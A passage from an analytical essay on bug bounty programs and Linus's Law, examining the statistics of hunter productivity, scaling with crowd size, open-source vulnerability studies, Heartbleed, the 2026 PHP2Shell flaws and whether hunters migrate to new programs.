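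The shape of the distribution also doesn't show which advantages a particular hunter had. Within individual HackerOne programs, Maillart and colleagues found a power law in which having ten times as many finds was about 43 times as rare, up to a limit of around 40 finds. At Open Bug Bounty, Ruohonen and Allodi found that a log-normal distribution fitted slightly better than a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the hunters' totals form a bell curve, which can happen when several independent advantages multiply. A hunter with four times the hours, twice the skill and a tool that works five times as fast would find 40 times as many bugs, though none of those differences is extraordinary.

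### Are the other hunters dispensable?

When the chapter came out, some people took it as evidence against relying on crowds at all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security* quotes Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the chapter, calling the idea of "many eyes" a myth. Trail of Bits suggested hiring the best hunters as consultants instead. Marten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, replied that the study covered only a fragment of the company's data, but agreed that finds follow a power law and that the top performers are orders of magnitude more productive than newcomers.

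The numbers in *Fixing a Hole* do not show that a program could manage without its less productive hunters. Losing one of them would mean about two fewer finds on average, which might go unnoticed, but losing all 1,200 could mean up to 2,523 fewer, compared with up to 1,622 for losing the top 90.

Both losses would probably be smaller than that, because others might have found some of the same bugs later. If the top hunters would eventually have found three-quarters of the bugs credited to everyone else, excluding the others would have lost only about 630 bugs, or 15% of the total. If they would have found just a quarter, the loss would have been nearly 1,900. The case for doing without the majority therefore depends on how many of their bugs the top hunters would also have found. Duplicate reports could help to measure that, but a count of bounties leaves them out. It also leaves out the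 work of reviewing reports that don't qualify for payment. According to Trail of Bits, only 4–5% of the bugs reported to the public programs of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified, and the occasional hunters may have sent more than their share of the rest.

A platform-wide ranking is also a poor guide to which hunters matter to one organisation. The top six hunters on HackerOne reported to nearly five programs each on average. Even if no two had worked on the same program, they would have covered fewer than 30 of the 61, so more than half of the programs received nothing from any of them. In *Diversity or Concentration?*, Huang, Siegel and colleagues studied 567 HackerOne hunters who had reported to more than one program between November 2013 and October 2015. On average, a hunter sent about 90% of her valid reports to her three main programs. The top hunters spread their work more widely,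 but still reported to only some of the programs.

An organisation also has to pick its hunters before it knows what they will find. The top 7% are the people who had found ten or more bugs by the end of the study, and some of them had probably been lucky or unusually active during those months. A fairer test would rank hunters by their finds in the first year and then count those same hunters' finds in the second. Newcomers can also become top hunters, and Mickos said that many rise quickly. When Google raised its rewards by up to 200% for the most serious bugs, the number of high-value reports rose significantly, and *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) attributes the increase to both veterans and new hunters. A program open only to established hunters would have missed the newcomers' share of that increase.

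The top hunters matter a great deal when they submit a very large share of the reports. Ruohonen and Allodi warn that Open Bug Bounty would probably receive substantially fewer reports if some of its most productive hunters left. This is plausible, since one person supplied a seventh of the total.

They also infer that simply adding hunters is unlikely to increase the number of reports by much. This doesn't follow from concentration alone. If new hunters resembled the existing ones, a typical newcomer might report ten flaws, but a hundred newcomers would report about 22,600 on average, or about 19,300 if the top hunter is left out of the calculation. A few of the hundred would make most of the reports, and the organisers could not know in advance which ones. The web is also so large that newcomers to Open Bug Bounty would not soon run out of flawed sites. Extra hunters would add little only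 if they were less productive than the earlier ones or mostly repeated their finds.

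## Do programs with more hunters find more bugs?

Programs with more hunters do record more bugs, almost in proportion to the size of the crowd. The main evidence comes from Maillart and colleagues, who collected the dates and amounts of the rewards that 35 public HackerOne programs had paid by February 2016. Another 45 public programs did not disclose their rewards in detail, and HackerOne did not reveal how many private programs it had. For each of the 35, they compared the number of hunters, *h*, with the number of rewarded bugs, *B*, and found a power law:

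*B* ∝ *h*<sup>1.10</sup>

The exponent is uncertain by about 0.03. A program with twice as many hunters as another found about 2.14 times as many bugs, and one with ten times as many hunters found about 12.6 times as many. The number of bugs found per hunter therefore rose by about 7% with each doubling of the crowd.

Others have found much the same pattern and drawn strong conclusions from it. HackerOne tells its customers that "more hackers make you more secure", citing a 2015 study by Zhao, Grossklags and Liu that found a very strong linear correlation between the number of hunters and the number of flaws fixed. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2022) credits Maillart and colleagues with confirming empirically that crowds find more bugs.

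The exponent of 1.10 comes from comparing 35 different programs, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the detection model, which applies to one program as hunters join it. In that model, each extra hunter adds less than the one before, and the exponent can't exceed 1.

### Hunters who find nothing

Maillart and colleagues describe *h* as the number of hunters "enrolled" in a program, but they mention collecting only reward records, so *h* appears to count only hunters who had earned at least one reward. If so, every hunter in the data necessarily found at least one bug, and anyone who searched without success is missing. This helps explain why the fit is so close, with the number of hunters accounting for more than 98% of the variation in the number of bugs on a logarithmic scale.

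Counting only successful hunters can hide steep diminishing returns. Suppose 100 people search one program, and 50 of them find a total of 100 bugs. In a similar program, 1,000 people search, and 100 of them find 200 bugs. Ten times as many searchers found only twice as many bugs, an exponent of 0.30. If we count only the successful hunters, twice as many found twice as many bugs, and the exponent is 1.

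The distribution of finds also suggests nearly linear scaling. Within a program, the share of hunters with at least *x* finds falls roughly as 1/*x*<sup>1.63</sup>. If this held from the first find on, about two-thirds of rewarded hunters would have exactly one find, and the average would be a little over two. With an exponent of 1 or less, the average would have no finite value, and one hunter could find more than everyone else combined in even the largest crowd. With 1.63 the average is finite, so a large crowd's total is about *h* times the average. The total should therefore grow almost in proportion to *h* if rewarded hunters have similar records in small and large programs.

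Chance may partly explain why the slope is above 1. Under the same distribution, about one hunter in 130 has 20 or more finds. A program with 20 rewarded hunters has a 14% chance of including one, and a program with 200 has a 78% chance. Most small programs therefore fall short of the long-run average per hunter, while large ones usually come closer to it. As a result, a line fitted to the logarithms of the counts will have a slope slightly above 1, even if hunters in large programs are no better than those in small ones.

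Maillart and colleagues put the upper limit of this power law at about 40 finds in their text but about 400 in a caption. The lower figure is much more plausible. Under the power law, only about one hunter in 17,400 would have 400 or more finds in a program. HackerOne's public programs had received only 10,997 valid reports by July 2015, according to Grossklags's slides in *Session 4*, from a US Federal Trade Commission conference. With so few reports, a limit of 400 would have been almost impossible to detect.

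### Large targets attract both hunters and finds

Even a full count of searchers would not solve another problem, that a program may have many hunters because it has many bugs. Grossklags, who co-wrote the scaling study, described part of this problem in his conference talk, explaining that popular websites attract more attention but are also often more complex, so there is more to attack (FTC 2016 transcript).

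Pay could also affect both the number of hunters and the number of bugs they find. In the regression Grossklags presented, an extra $100 in a program's average bounty was associated with about three more reports a month. Higher pay can attract more hunters and lead each of them to search longer.

The programs also differed in age. A program that opened in 2013 had more time to attract hunters than one that opened in 2015, and its hunters had more time to find a second or third bug. Larger crowds could therefore have found more bugs per hunter because they had been searching for longer. The fit that produced the exponent of 1.10 uses only the numbers of hunters and bugs, so it doesn't adjust for age, pay or the size of the software.

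In the same study, Maillart and colleagues ran a regression on the number of reports each program received per month, using the program's age, average bounty and website popularity. These factors explained 32% of the variation. The figure rose to 65% when they also gave each program its own baseline, which suggests that some programs receive far more reports than others for lasting reasons other than popularity and pay.

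If hunters choose programs by what they expect to find, the scaling across programs can be linear even though each program has steep diminishing returns. Suppose that *h* hunters find *s*√*h* bugs in a program, where *s* is larger for larger software. Four times as many hunters then find only twice as many bugs. Suppose also that hunters keep joining until the average has fallen to two finds each, after which newcomers go elsewhere. Three programs of different sizes would end up like this:

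| Program | Bugs that *h* hunters find | Hunters who join | Bugs they find | Bugs that twice as many hunters would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10√*h* | 25 | 50 | 71 |
| Medium | 20√*h* | 100 | 200 | 283 |
| Large | 40√*h* | 400 | 800 | 1,131 |

Across the three programs, the number of bugs is exactly proportional to the number of hunters. Yet if the medium program recruited another 100 hunters, it would find only 83 more bugs, not the 200 that a plot of the three programs would suggest. Any curve with diminishing returns, not just the square root, would give the same straight line, because hunters' choices between programs keep the number of finds per hunter the same in each. The exponent then reflects how hunters spread themselves between programs, not how many bugs an extra hunter would add.

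Real hunters do respond to their prospects, though not by such a neat rule. Maillart and colleagues found that new programs draw hunters away from older ones.

Having many people examine the same software holds the target fixed, which the comparison of 35 programs can't do. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018) describe such an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, in which a random half of the reviewers had a 95% chance of finding all the bugs between them. Doubling that group would usually have added nothing. A large live system probably has many more hard bugs than the software in an experiment, so its hunters would take longer to run out of new ones.

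### Are hunters complements or substitutes?

Maillart and colleagues also argue that no single hunter can find most of a program's bugs, because each finds only a limited number of them. They conclude that organisations should treat hunters as complements rather than substitutes.

Their example is the ride-hailing company Uber, which designed its 2016 bounty program partly to choose hunters to hire. This fits the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a firm that repeatedly buys from the same or similar suppliers can save the cost of each transaction by bringing the work in-house. Maillart and colleagues object that hunters are not similar enough for this to work, since each brings a different combination of skills and mindset. They also warn that hunters who don't expect a job offer may put less effort into such a program, which would shrink the crowd.

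In economics, two things are complements if having one makes the other more valuable, like a printer and ink. Two hunters would be complements if they found more bugs together than the sum of what each would have found alone. This could happen if one learned a technique from the other's report. In most bounty programs, though, hunters can't see one another's open reports, so two of them will usually find at most the sum of their separate totals, and fewer if their finds overlap. Maillart and colleagues seem to make the weaker claim that each hunter finds bugs the others would miss.

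A limit on each hunter's finds doesn't show that more hunters would find more bugs. Suppose two hunters would each find the same 40 bugs if they worked alone. Since only the first person to report a bug gets paid, each might earn 20 rewards. Each hunter's total would look limited, and their rewarded finds would not overlap. Yet the program could lose either hunter and still learn of all 40 bugs, though some later. The rewards alone can't distinguish these two from a pair who could each find only 20 bugs, all of them different.

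Real hunters overlap less than this, but Cuevas and colleagues put duplicates at 30–40% of submissions, so somebody else could have supplied many of the finds. A hunter may also have few finds because she spent only a few evenings on the program. Maillart and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on how long people spent searching.

The study's advice depends on the answer to this question. Maillart and colleagues recommend that programs put their resources into recruiting new hunters rather than keeping those who have already done well. HackerOne cites the same study to support the opposite advice, that programs should retain their hunters. HackerOne emphasizes that a hunter's average bounty rises with each further find, while Maillart and colleagues stress that her chance of another find falls faster than the bounty rises.

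A program may be able to attract both new and returning hunters. In HackerOne's figures, returning hunters made up roughly a third of the monthly crowd in the average program and in the best-attended ones, so the largest crowds had more of each group. These figures don't show whether attracting one group helped to attract the other, or whether appealing programs attracted both.

### Variety on Wooyun

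To learn whether hunters differ, researchers have to look at what each one finds as well as how much. Zhao and colleagues did this in their 2014 study of Wooyun, which covered the platform's first three and a half years. By then, its hunters had reported flaws in 4,269 websites, according to Schaffhauser's *Research Examines Role of White Hat Hacker Community* (2015). Hunters could choose almost any target. Wooyun accepted reports about nearly any organisation and published a report if the organisation had not fixed the flaw within 45 days, according to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*.

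Zhao and colleagues examined diversity by comparing how many reports hunters sent, the kinds and severity of the flaws they found, and the popularity of the affected websites. They also compared the 191 most prolific hunters, who had submitted about half of the reports, with everyone else. Peters reports that most of the prolific hunters specialised in two common kinds of flaw, cross-site scripting and SQL injection (slipping commands into a website's database), while the other group found more of the less common kinds, such as ways around access restrictions, ways to run commands on a server, and errors in a site's logic.

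The two groups sent similar numbers of reports, so volume alone doesn't explain the larger group's wider range. That makes this comparison better evidence for variety than the HackerOne scaling. But it may exaggerate how narrow the best hunters are. As on Open Bug Bounty, ranking hunters by number of reports tends to favour people who look for one common flaw across thousands of websites. A skilled hunter who spends weeks on one obscure logic error will rank low.

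No individual hunter dominated Wooyun. Peters reports that top contributors seem to have supplied only 2–4% of the reports, a much smaller share than on Open Bug Bounty. Grossklags's slides, which cover Wooyun up to July 2015, show that occasional contributors as a group did almost as well as the top hunters at finding high-severity flaws.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that managers should try to attract as many hunters as possible, because more participation would probably bring more diversity and discoveries. Over the period they studied, the number of active hunters grew, reports of high-severity flaws overtook those of low-severity ones, and reports about little-visited websites overtook those about the most popular ones. These changes fit their argument, but the crowd became larger and more varied at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much size and variety each contributed. New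 tools and a better-known platform could have had similar effects.

They also proposed a search tool to help hunters avoid repeating one another's work, and suggested that programs publish more technical detail about past flaws so that hunters could learn from them. If the second idea worked, hunters would become what economists call complements, because one hunter's find would help others find more bugs.

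Wooyun's later growth shows how extra hunters can remain productive. The first column of figures below comes from the 2014 study, and the second from Grossklags's slides. The comparison is rough because the study counted websites and the slides count organisations.

| Wooyun | First three and a half years | To July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 3,254 | 7,744 |
| Reports | 16,446 | 64,134 |
| Websites or organisations | 4,269 | 17,328 |
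| Reports per hunter | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| Reports per website or organisation | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The number of hunters on Wooyun more than doubled, and the number of reports nearly quadrupled. These figures alone would give an exponent of about 1.6, well above the 1.10 on HackerOne. But the number of targets also roughly quadrupled, which gave hunters far more places to look, and the average target received no more reports than before. Hunters who had joined early also had more time to add to their totals. HackerOne's public programs belonged to only 99 organisations in July 2015, with an average of 111 bugs each. A company with one program can't offer its hunters thousands of new websites, so Wooyun's growth is a poor guide to what a larger crowd would find there.

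## Does the record of open-source software support the eyeballs claim?

Raymond's claim was about open-source software, so the history of open-source projects is a more direct test of it than bounty records are. That history offers little support for the idea that code with many contributors or users has few flaws. In the best-known study, the files that the most people had worked on were the most likely to have security flaws, although the study counted the people who changed the code rather than those who read it.

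### Many developers in the Linux kernel

*Secure open source collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) examined the version of the Linux kernel that Red Hat distributed in 2005. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as other files.

Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, describes the method in more detail. The kernel's version control log records who changed each file and when. In the 16 months before the release, 557 developers changed 10,454 files. Meneely and Williams traced each vulnerability reported over the next five years to the files that developers had to patch, and found 284 vulnerable files.

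Of the files that nine or more developers had worked on, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest. However, there were only about 60 such files, and they made up just 9.5% of all vulnerable files.

Meneely and Williams also built a network of developers, linking two people if they had changed the same file within a month of each other. They scored each link by how many of the shortest paths between developers run through it, so a link between otherwise separate groups scores far higher than one inside a close-knit group. For example, if a single link joins two groups of five developers, all 25 of the shortest paths between the groups run through it. Vulnerable files had an average score of 124, and other files 18. Meneely and Williams took this as support for Raymond, reasoning that separate groups who work on the same file don't benefit from each other's perspectives.

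They repeated the study on the PHP programming language and Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. In all three projects, files with six or more developers were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable as files with fewer. Williams (2020) wrote on a lecture slide that the result was "not quite what Linus' Law says".

### Why this isn't a test of eyeballs

These studies counted only people who had changed the file, and anyone who changes a file can add a flaw as well as notice one. Someone who reads the file carefully but changes nothing doesn't appear in the log. The studies therefore show what happens when many people write the same code, which Raymond's slogan doesn't cover.

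Files with many developers also differ from other files in ways that could explain their flaws. In an early version of the Linux study, Meneely and Williams (2008), in *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities*, reported that vulnerable files averaged 676 lines of code and 13.7 changes, while other files averaged 272 lines and 4.1 changes. They then tested how well each measure could pick out the vulnerable files on its own:

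| Measure | Share of all files flagged | Share of vulnerable files caught |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 15.2% | 47.8% |
| Number of developers | 10.2% | 45.9% |
| Number of changes | 7.4% | 42.9% |

The number of developers was a better predictor of vulnerabilities than file length, so length alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the number of changes was at least as good a predictor, and the two counts are hard to separate because nine developers must make at least nine changes. Suppose that each change has a 1% chance of adding a vulnerability, whoever makes it. A file with three changes then has a 3% chance of being vulnerable, and a file with 58 changes has a 44% chance. That is close to the gap in the Linux data, even though the number of developers has no effect in this example.

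Other evidence also links flaws to the amount of change. In a more recent analysis of the kernel, Qu (2026) found that Intel made 8.4% of the changes and introduced about 11% of the bugs. Meneely and colleagues traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the changes that introduced them, and found that these changes were on average more than twice as large as others. A change was also twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability if its author was new to that code. A file with many developers has had many newcomers, so having many developers may do some harm of its own.

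Another problem is that Meneely and Williams counted a file as vulnerable only if somebody had found a vulnerability in it. *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (2025) warns that all research of this kind can observe only the flaws that people report. Suppose that two files have one flaw each, and that readers have a 40% chance of finding the flaw in the busy file but a 2.5% chance of finding the one in the file that gets little attention. Busy files would then appear 16 times as likely to be vulnerable, although the code is equally bad. Some of the difference that Meneely and Williams found could therefore exist because more eyeballs do find more bugs.

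One way around this is to have a program check every file in the same way. A study called *Linus's Law* did this with tools that scan code for common programming flaws. In seven Java projects, files with more developers tended to have more flaws. In almost 100 Python projects, the researchers found no correlation between flaws and the number of forks, which are copies of a project that people make, often to change it. Neither result suggests that more developers mean fewer flaws, though the scanners find only the kinds of flaw they have rules for, and many of those are unrelated to security.

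### Counting reviewers

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, allows a closer test because its developers review one another's changes and the project records who reviewed each one. In 2014, Meneely and seven colleagues analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that reviewers missed. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size.

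This doesn't show that extra reviewers do harm, since developers may ask more people to look at code they already consider risky. But it is still hard to reconcile with the simple version of Raymond's claim, because these people were definitely looking at the code.

The reviewers' experience seemed to matter more than their number. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

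### Heartbleed

Critics of Raymond's claim most often cite Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL had a "heartbeat" feature, in which one computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. The code did not check the stated length. An attacker could send a single byte, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive nearly 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

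A contributor wrote the code in 2011, and one of OpenSSL's main developers reviewed it and added it to the project. It was part of the official release from March 2012, and no one reported the flaw until April 2014. The missing check was easy to understand once somebody pointed it out, so the bug was shallow in that sense, but it lasted two years in code that anyone could read.

OpenSSL had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although much of the web depended on it. Security specialists eventually found the flaw. Neel Mehta of Google found it while going through the code line by line, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently at about the same time while improving a security testing tool.

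Defenders of the claim reply that people could have read the code but hardly anyone did. Raymond told the *New York Times* in 2014 that in this case there had been no eyeballs. The blog post *Are All Bugs Shallow?* says the fault lies in how open-source projects are maintained, not in the law. *Understanding Linus's Law for open source security* adds that not every user is a programmer, and that people who want to trust a piece of code completely have to audit it themselves. Dirk Hohndel, then VMware's chief open source officer, said in eSecurity Planet's *With So Many Eyeballs, Is Open Source Security Better?* that the law still works but that wider problems in software development matter at least as much.

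The detection model supports this reply, because users who never read the code don't help find flaws in it. Even if 20 people read it and each has a 5% chance of noticing a given flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is 36%.

However, this reply makes the claim much harder to test. If every flaw that survives for years shows only that too few people were looking, no flaw can count against the claim. A fair test must count readers separately from what they found, but open-source projects don't record who has read their code. The records of who reported flaws in Linux, Mozilla, PHP and Apache, like bounty records, leave out people who searched and found nothing. The defenders have also given up the attractive part of the claim, that publishing code and attracting many users would be enough to make the code secure.

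### The PHP flaws of 2026

A more recent case involves PHP, a language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, the project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found the first in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, during an OpenAI-funded audit of PHP's source code. Google's Wiz team independently found the flaws some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool.

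At least one of the flaws was about ten years old. Cross (2026), in *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that Wiz's researchers thought AI had made it much easier to turn a "decade-old bug" into a working attack. Calif also found an older PHP flaw that year by pairing AI models with human experts, which Ryan A. (2026) described in May in *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP*.

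Unlike with Heartbleed, somebody noticed part of the problem much earlier. A developer saw the first signs of one PHP2Shell flaw in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's statement, as summarised in *Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026). The developers could not agree on a fix, and work stalled for months (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). Only the AI-assisted research of August 2026 showed how serious the flaw was. This fits Torvalds's distinction between finding a problem and understanding it, because full understanding took about two years and the fix was not obvious to the people who knew about the flaw.

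Few people had the chance to help with the PHP vulnerability, because only a small team of maintainers knew of it before it became public (Ferreira, 2026, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*). Projects usually keep security flaws private until they have a fix, so that attackers can't use them, but this also excludes the large "co-developer base" that Raymond's argument relies on. Like OpenSSL in 2014, PHP had only one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*.

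Calif was cautious about crediting AI models with supplying the missing eyeballs. It had used only generally available models, and it said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. Calif's *php2shell* (2026) starts with a related flaw that the PHP security specialist Stefan Esser discovered in 2004. Models can read far more code than volunteers have time for, but in this case experts who already knew PHP's weak points directed them.

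The discovery also helped Sebastian Bergmann, who created the PHP testing tool PHPUnit, to find another flaw. He wrote down what the first two flaws had in common as a rule that a program could check: once PHP has finished with a request, nothing that remains may point into that request's memory. Two weeks after the emergency release, a test he was running to confirm a different bug crashed in an unexpected place, and the check identified the variable responsible. *The wrong crash* (Bergmann, 2026) explains that this was another critical flaw, which PHP fixed on November 19. Raymond had this kind of cooperation in mind, but it could begin only after the first flaws became public.

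### Which reading survives?

The strongest reading of the claim, that no bugs will remain in code with enough users, is false. Few programs have more users than PHP, and it had a critical flaw for about a decade.

Raymond's longer version is harder to judge because he claims only that someone will characterize "almost every" problem quickly. Heartbleed and PHP2Shell were both exceptions, but people remember them because they were so serious and lasted so long, and we can't tell from them how common such flaws are. The claim is more plausible for bugs that disrupt ordinary use, which neither of these flaws did.

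The open-source record is consistent with a weaker version of the claim, that code becomes safer when more people with the right skills examine it closely. The Chromium results fit this version, and so do both discoveries of Heartbleed, which came from specialists whose job was to look for flaws. But the record doesn't show how many such people a project needs.

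## Do finds fall as a program ages, and do hunters leave for new programs?

A bounty program has a launch date and a date for every find, whereas open-source projects don't record who examined their code or when. Finds usually surge at launch and then fall, quickly at first and later very slowly. It is less clear how much of the fall is due to hunters leaving for newer programs.

### The launch surge and the long decline

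New programs receive their first valid report within 24 hours of launch in 77% of cases, according to HackerOne's *Hackers Report First Security Vulnerability to 77% of Customers Within 24 Hours* (2019). Grossklags told an FTC conference in 2016 that early reports might be of flaws hunters had stockpiled, or that the launch might have prompted a burst of new searching.

Maillart and colleagues measured what happened next in their 35 HackerOne programs. They scaled the weekly counts to make the programs comparable, took the median for each week since launch, and fitted a power law, with *t* as the number of weeks:

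weekly finds ∝ *t*<sup>−0.40</sup>

If a program gets ten finds in its first week, this curve gives the following figures:

| Week | Finds that week | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 30 |
| 26 | 2.7 | 108 |
| 52 | 2.1 | 168 |
| 104 | 1.6 | 260 |

Week 52 brings only about 21% as many finds as week 1. If the organisation closed the program then, it would miss 92 finds in the second year, a little over half the first year's total.

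The curve is only a rough guide to any one program. Twitter's finds stayed almost constant, and those of the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch. HackerOne's platform was just over two years old when the data ended, so only the earliest programs could contribute to the last part of the curve. The exponent is uncertain by about 0.04, and a label on the study's own graph gives it as −0.34, which would put week 52 at 26% of week 1. Maillart and colleagues write that most discoveries come from the peak in the first weeks, but their curve puts only 18% of the first year's finds in the first four weeks, so it may understate the early surge.

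In their 2015 study of HackerOne and Wooyun, Zhao, Grossklags and Liu had already found that reports declined over time for most of the HackerOne programs they tested, but rose for most of the Wooyun organisations. Grossklags explained at the FTC conference that they selected programs that had run for at least four months and received at least 50 reports. They used a Laplace trend test, which checks whether reports came earlier, on average, than they would have at a constant rate.

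Grossklags argued that a decline suggests better security if other things stay roughly equal, and Penn State described the HackerOne trend as a sign of continuous improvement. But a launch surge alone can produce the same result. If a program gets 30 reports in its first month and five in each of the next 11, the test would show a clear decline over the year, although nothing changed after the first month. If those 30 reports were mostly stockpiled bugs, fixing them did make the organisation safer, but the trend would not be evidence that it was still improving.

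Grossklags thought reports were rising on Wooyun because many organisations there were poorly prepared to handle them. But Wooyun's crowd was also growing quickly, and more hunters could have produced more reports even if the websites' security had stayed the same. Similarly, reports to a HackerOne program could fall because fewer people were searching.

### A slower decline than in ordinary testing

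Bounty finds fall more slowly than the *k*/*t* pattern that Brady and colleagues explained for ordinary software testing. If weekly finds followed that pattern, week 52 would bring 2% as many as week 1, and the second year would add about 15% of the first year's total. Maillart and colleagues suggest that the slower decline may be because people put off tasks when they have more urgent ones, and because each hunter who joins may attract others, so some of the searching happens long after launch.

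The mix of bugs could also explain the slower decline. The *k*/*t* pattern assumes that every tenfold band of rarity holds the same number of bugs. If each band instead held about four times as many bugs as the next more common one, finds would fall as *t*<sup>−0.40</sup> under steady testing. New code could slow the decline too, by adding easy bugs after hunters had found the old ones. The shape of the curve therefore can't show whether hunters are working through a fixed stock of bugs.

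### The case for moving on

Hunters may also have a financial reason to leave. Maillart and colleagues compare a hunter's position to the St. Petersburg lottery, an old puzzle about a coin-tossing game in which each further round is less likely but pays more. In their model, the expected payoff is the chance of finding a *k*-th bug multiplied by the total reward for *k* bugs. They estimated both from the HackerOne data, first within single programs and then for each hunter's finds across all programs:

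| | Within one program | Across all programs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a *k*-th bug | *k*<sup>−1.85</sup> | *k*<sup>−1.05</sup> |
| Total reward for *k* bugs | *k*<sup>1.40</sup> | *k*<sup>1.24</sup> |
| Expected payoff | *k*<sup>−0.45</sup> | *k*<sup>0.19</sup> |
| Payoff at ten bugs, if it is 1 at one bug | 0.35 | 1.55 |

Within one program, ten bugs earn about 25 times as much as one bug, but a hunter is about 71 times less likely to find ten than to find one. The expected payoff from ten bugs is therefore about two-thirds lower than from one. When bugs are counted across all programs, it is 55% higher. Maillart and colleagues conclude that hunters do better by searching many programs than by exploring one in depth.

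An organisation could try to keep its hunters by paying more for each further bug. In the model, the payoff would stop falling only if ten bugs paid at least 71 times as much as one. A program that finds twice as many bugs already pays about 2.4 times as much in total, so Maillart and colleagues question whether programs can afford this in the long run.

The model is less useful to a hunter deciding whether to stay. Its "chance" of a tenth bug appears to be the share of all hunters in the data who reached ten, but a hunter with nine needs to know how often people with nine find another. Under the same power law, about 82% of them do, compared with 28% of those with one find. The tenth bug would also earn about 3.4 times as much as the first, so on these figures a hunter with nine finds has a better reason to stay than a hunter with one.

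Part of this difference arises because hunters who reach nine are probably more skilled or persistent than those who stop at one. The model also can't separate hunters who ran out of bugs from those who lost interest, since both stop appearing in the records, and it leaves out the time and effort of searching. The table's two columns don't show whether a hunter's next ten hours would earn more in an old program or a new one, which is what hunters need to know. A hunter's total across all programs can never be smaller than her total in one, so more hunters were bound to reach ten across all programs than in a single one.

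HackerOne gives hunters the opposite advice. It says lasting relationships with programs pay off because most programs steadily raise rewards as the quality and impact of reports increase. HackerOne sells its service to those programs, so it has an interest in keeping hunters loyal, but its advice is consistent with the rising rewards in Maillart and colleagues' data.

Most hunters who use several programs concentrate on a few. Huang and colleagues found that hunters' three main programs supplied 90% of their valid reports and about 96% of their bounties. Hunters with low reputations spread their reports relatively widely, those with medium reputations concentrated on a few programs, and the top hunters branched out again. Huang and colleagues recommend that newcomers build a reputation in a few programs before adding more. A hunter could still drop one of her three main programs for a new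 one, but these findings don't suggest that hunters constantly move to every program that launches.

### Reports after a rival launches

If hunters leave for new programs, existing programs should receive fewer reports when new ones open. Maillart and colleagues tested this with their regression on monthly reports, using 1,212 observations that each covered one program in one month. (Their 35 programs could have supplied at most 945 by February 2016, so the regression must include other programs or later months.) After controlling for age, website popularity and average bounty, they found that each program that opened in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program. They also found weak evidence that existing programs lost more reports when the new ones paid better.

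They had expected older programs to lose the most, since hunters would have the least left to find there. In fact, older programs lost less. In the version of the regression that gives each program its own baseline, the estimated effect of one launch depends on the age of the existing program:

| Age of the existing program | Change in its monthly reports |
|---|---|
| Just launched | −1.2 |
| 6 months | −0.8 |
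| 12 months | −0.3 |
| 18 months | +0.1 |
| 24 months | +0.6 |

Maillart and colleagues suspect that this happened because they measured the number of reports lost rather than the percentage. An old program gets fewer reports, so it has fewer to lose. That could explain a smaller loss, but not a gain after about 16 months. The gain may be an artifact of fitting a straight line to the effect of age. It could also be real, if a launch brings new people to the platform and some of them then try older programs.

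### A larger study with private programs

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, found no clear sign that new programs take reports from existing ones. They used HackerOne's internal records from August 2014 to January 2020, with over 3,800 monthly observations and more than 50,000 valid reports. Unlike Maillart and colleagues, they could include private programs. Every program in their sample had started out private, paid hackers in cash, and bought HackerOne's program management service.

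They criticised the earlier regression because cause and effect might be reversed, with new organisations joining HackerOne because existing programs were receiving many reports. This is a real problem, but it would usually hide migration rather than exaggerate it. If organisations tend to launch programs when reports are high, launches and reports will rise together, and any loss to existing programs will look smaller than it is. The bias could exaggerate migration only if organisations joined after a delay, when the busy period was already ending.

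Ideally, programs would open in randomly chosen months. Sridhar and Ng instead used an instrumental variable, something that affects the number of launches but has no other connection with reports at existing programs. They chose the number of data breaches made public in the United States over the previous nine months, on the theory that news of breaches pushes company boards to sign up. They predicted each month's launches from the number of breaches, then tested whether existing programs received fewer reports when the prediction was higher. Launches that happened because HackerOne had recently been successful should not affect this comparison.

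The method works only if breaches don't affect reports in any other way. But news of a breach might lead HackerOne's existing customers to raise their rewards, or lead hunters to look for similar flaws elsewhere.

| Method | Change in monthly reports for each new program | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.038 | 0.01 |
| Instrumental variable | −0.067 | 0.08 |
| Instrumental variable, with each program's own baseline | −0.148 | 0.16 |

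The standard error measures uncertainty, and the usual margin is about two standard errors either way. For the second row, this gives a range from a loss of 0.22 reports to a gain of 0.09. Since the range includes zero, Sridhar and Ng call the effect statistically insignificant. Their ordinary regression did find a significant loss, as Maillart and colleagues had. Using the instrumental variable made the estimated loss larger, as we would expect if reverse causation had hidden part of it, but also much less certain.

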